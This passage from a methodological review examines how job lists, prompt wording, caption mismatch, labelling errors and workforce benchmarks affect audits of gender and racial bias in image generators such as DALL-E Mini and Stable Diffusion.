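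The choice of jobs affects the results for race as well. Breuer and Keil's 20 jobs included none for which DALL-E Mini drew mostly people of colour. But *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2025) reports that Cheong and colleagues, including Ferreira, found roughly equal numbers of white and non-white figures in DALL-E Mini's pictures of pastors and rappers. A list with more jobs like these would have made DALL-E Mini's pictures look less uniformly white.

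### Prompt wording

Cheong and colleagues typed single words, whereas most later auditors used phrases. Some changes in phrasing affect the results more than others. Girrbach and colleagues found no significant shift towards either gender when they replaced only "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reported a much larger effect from prompts that also varied the setting. In sets of 500 pictures, Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work". In a test by Kamali and colleagues, describing a job instead of naming it lowered Midjourney's share of men by 16 percentage points.

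Longer prompts can have the opposite effect. Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write short stories about judges, poets, pastors and rappers without giving anyone's gender or race, and then had DALL-E 3 illustrate them. The main figure was a man in 76 of the 80 pictures and white in 72. Every judge and pastor was a white man. Ferreira concluded that these pictures were even more uniform than DALL-E Mini's, and suggested that the detailed prompts had bypassed OpenAI's measures for adding variety.

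The generator and the type of prompt both changed, so this cannot be read as a decline from DALL-E Mini to DALL-E 3. Ferreira also requested ten illustrations at a time in one conversation, and noticed that the system became worse at balancing demographics as a task was repeated, so the pictures were not independent.

### Training captions and audit prompts

Some audits ask whether a generator exaggerates the bias in its training data. Seshadri and colleagues argue that a mismatch between training captions and audit prompts can make this exaggeration look larger than it is. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations with four prompts, and compared the results with training pictures whose captions named the same jobs. Their measure was

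amplification = |female percentage in generated pictures − 50| − |female percentage in training pictures − 50|

In one example, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. However, women appear in 40% of the training pictures whose captions state a gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. An audit prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions without a gender, and compared with those pictures, the amplification is zero.

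People seem to mention gender in captions more often when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of female mechanics had their gender stated in the caption, compared with 30% of male mechanics. Across all jobs, 59.5% of captions contained explicit gender information. Some job titles also had different meanings in the captions and the generated images. "President" often meant the head of a company or club in the training data, while Stable Diffusion generated images of national leaders.

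Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Comparison | Amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
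| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two-thirds of the measured amplification. The 0.68 in the last row is less informative because most of those captions specified a gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05.

The remaining amplification varied by prompt. With similar captions and no gender words, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of", so the corrected mismatch does not explain all of it. The calculation also leaves out jobs where the majority gender differs between the training pictures and the generated ones. If a model turned a mostly female job into a mostly male one, that job would not count, so the average could miss part of a tendency to default to men.

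In a follow-up, *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) accept that the mismatch accounts for much of the measured amplification. But they found that changing the settings used to turn noise into a picture could also raise or lower bias in an already trained model. They tested Stable Diffusion and small models trained on deliberately biased pictures. They warn that comparing a model's pictures with the workforce cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or only reproduced it.

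The argument does not undermine findings that a generator draws a smaller share of women than the workforce has, because users also type short prompts and see the same skewed pictures whatever the cause. But it limits what researchers can conclude about causes from an audit. The 12.57 and 4.35 points for Stable Diffusion cannot be used to correct DALL-E Mini's results, because DALL-E Mini learned from different collections of captions.

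### Blurred faces and labelling errors

When a face is too blurred to read, a labeller may rely on clothing or surroundings. Labellers in the study of religion in DALL-E Mini's pictures did this deliberately, counting a robed figure as Muslim in front of a mosque but not against a plain background. If labellers judged gender from a hard hat in the same way, they would count some women with blurred faces as men and make the pictures look more uniform.

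None of the DALL-E Mini audits measured how often the job influenced labellers' judgement of gender, but even a modest effect would matter in small sets. Suppose a generator draws women in 20% of its pictures of engineers, and a labeller mistakes half of them for men. The chance that all nine pictures in a set are labelled as men then rises from 13% to 39%. Auditors could measure the effect by asking people to label only the heads, without telling them the job. Girrbach and colleagues' cropping removes most of the background but leaves the clothes visible.

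Random errors in labeling gender can make a set of images look more balanced than it is. If software mislabels 5% of men as women, a set that contains only men will appear to be 5% women. Accuracy varies widely with the software and the pictures. *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, by Cho, Zala and Bansal, reports that CLIP identified gender correctly in 65.8% of real photographs from the Adience collection and BLIP-2 in 82.4%. Seshadri and colleagues, who also used CLIP, cite an accuracy above 95% on another collection of faces.

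BLIP-2 agreed with a human labeller 99.2% of the time on generated pictures, but the labeller had skipped any figure whose gender was unclear. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how BLIP-2 would do on DALL-E Mini's distorted faces. Gupta and Brown's check of DeepFace used pictures by newer models, so it is equally weak evidence of how DeepFace would do on those faces.

### Unclear figures and groups

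Auditors also have to decide what to do with figures they cannot label. Suppose 100 pictures contain 60 men, 10 women and 30 unclear figures. Leaving out the unclear figures gives a female share of 14%, but the true share could be from 10% to 40%. In Gupta and Brown's test, DeepFace labelled every picture "man" or "woman". Seshadri and colleagues kept only the pictures that CLIP labelled with at least 90% confidence. Such a rule would remove more pictures from a generator that draws faces badly, and the remaining pictures might not be typical.

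Excluding pictures could have changed the result for occupations only slightly in Girrbach and colleagues' audit of newer models. The researchers discarded 3% to 8% of the occupation pictures, so counting every discarded picture as showing a woman would raise the average female share by at most 8 percentage points.

Pictures of several people create a bigger problem because audits classify them differently. At least 56 of Ferreira's 80 pictures had a man as the main figure and a woman in the background. Ferreira classified these as male, based on the main figure, so they could count as evidence of a strong male default. Girrbach and colleagues would have discarded them for showing both genders. Böckling and colleagues would have counted every person, so the same pictures could have shown a mixed group.

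### Which workers count as cleaners

Gupta and Brown's benchmark for "cleaner", 46% women, is a weighted average of two US job categories, janitors and maids. The table shows how the amplification gap against the workforce would change if the benchmark used only one of these categories.

| Generator | Women in pictures | Gap, janitors (29%) | Gap, combined (46%) | Gap, maids (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
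| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14% | −15 | −32 | −75 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 20% | −9 | −26 | −69 |
| SDXL | 9% | −20 | −37 | −80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 8% | −21 | −38 | −81 |
| GPT-image-1 | 35% | +6 | −11 | −54 |

(Gupta and Brown give the largest gap against the combined figure as 42 points, but 46 − 8 is 38.)

All four Stable Diffusion versions drew too few women by any of these benchmarks, though the size of the gap varies by 60 points depending on the benchmark. Whether GPT-image-1 drew too many or too few also depends on the benchmark, although its 35% comes from only 20 pictures. Changing the benchmark shifts every generator's gap by the same amount, so the differences between generators are the same in every column. The choice of benchmark therefore can't create an apparent change between versions within one audit, but it can when two audits match the same word to different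 categories.

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2022) avoids some of this ambiguity with a more specific prompt, "a housekeeper", and uses the figures for maids and housekeeping cleaners.

Even a job title that seems clear can have conflicting benchmarks. Gupta and Brown put women at 34% of judges, while Ferreira writes that women are the majority. A set of images showing only male judges would underrepresent women by 34 points against the first benchmark and by more than 50 points against the second.

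### Model versions and settings

In the test by Leppälampi and colleagues, the share of women in images from two commercial tools differed by 45 percentage points for jobs that employ men and women about equally. The result of comparing DALL-E Mini with newer generators therefore depends heavily on which ones the auditor picks.

The language model that writes the prompt can change as well. Ferreira had two versions of ChatGPT write positive stories about pastors and give each pastor a gender and ethnicity. ChatGPT-3.5 made eight of ten pastors white, compared with two of ten for ChatGPT-4o. If a tool wrote such details into its image prompts, updating the language model alone could change who appeared in the pictures.

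### Pilots in four audits

Pilots are a useful test case because several teams included them and the benchmark is relatively clear. About 9% of US pilots are women.

| Audit | Generator | Pictures of pilots | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheong and colleagues | DALL-E Mini | A small set | 100% |
| Cho and colleagues | An early Stable Diffusion | 9 | 78% |
| Gupta and Brown | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL | 100 each | 80–88% |
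| Gupta and Brown | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 100 | 98% |

Cho and colleagues publish a score from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women) instead of a percentage. The spacing of their scores implies nine pictures per job, so the −0.56 for pilots corresponds to seven men and two women. In the same test, minDALL-E produced six men and three women, but minDALL-E is a different model from Dayma's DALL-E Mini.

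The results for early versions of Stable Diffusion are consistent. Naik and Nushi, who used crowd workers to label images, also found that an early version showed a higher share of women among pilots than the workforce has. Cho and colleagues labelled images with BLIP-2, and Gupta and Brown used DeepFace. The three teams used different labelling methods and prompts but found results in the same direction, so the finding probably does not depend on one team's choices.

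The rise to 98% men in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is also well supported, because Gupta and Brown used the same prompts, seeds and labeller for every version. Even the earlier version that drew the most men drew only 88%, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The newest version also exaggerates the real imbalance, since a generator that matched the workforce would draw two or fewer women in only about 1 of every 200 sets of 100 pictures.

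DALL-E Mini's nine images of pilots all showed men, but this is too little evidence to place it in this sequence. A generator that matched the workforce would produce nine men 43% of the time, one like the early Stable Diffusion versions 13% to 32% of the time, and one like Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 83% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with all of them, and it does not establish that the early versions of Stable Diffusion improved on DALL-E Mini or that the newest one returned to its level.

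### Comparisons that the designs allow

The most reliable comparisons come from audits that ran the same test on two generators. Gupta and Brown's results can show how the share of men changed between versions of Stable Diffusion, even if DeepFace's errors make the exact percentages uncertain. Bansal and colleagues' uniformity scores, also from a shared test, were 0.90 for DALL-E Mini and 0.84 for an early Stable Diffusion, which suggests a small difference at most. If CLIP relied more on the job shown when faces were blurred, that would have raised DALL-E Mini's score more than Stable Diffusion's.

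Comparisons between separate audits support only rough conclusions about large differences. For example, people of colour made up 4% of the people in Breuer and Keil's DALL-E Mini pictures and 26% or more in Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion pictures. Sampling error cannot explain that gap, but different job lists and unchecked race labels could explain part of it. Readers could infer almost nothing about the generators from a difference of five or ten percentage points between two such audits.
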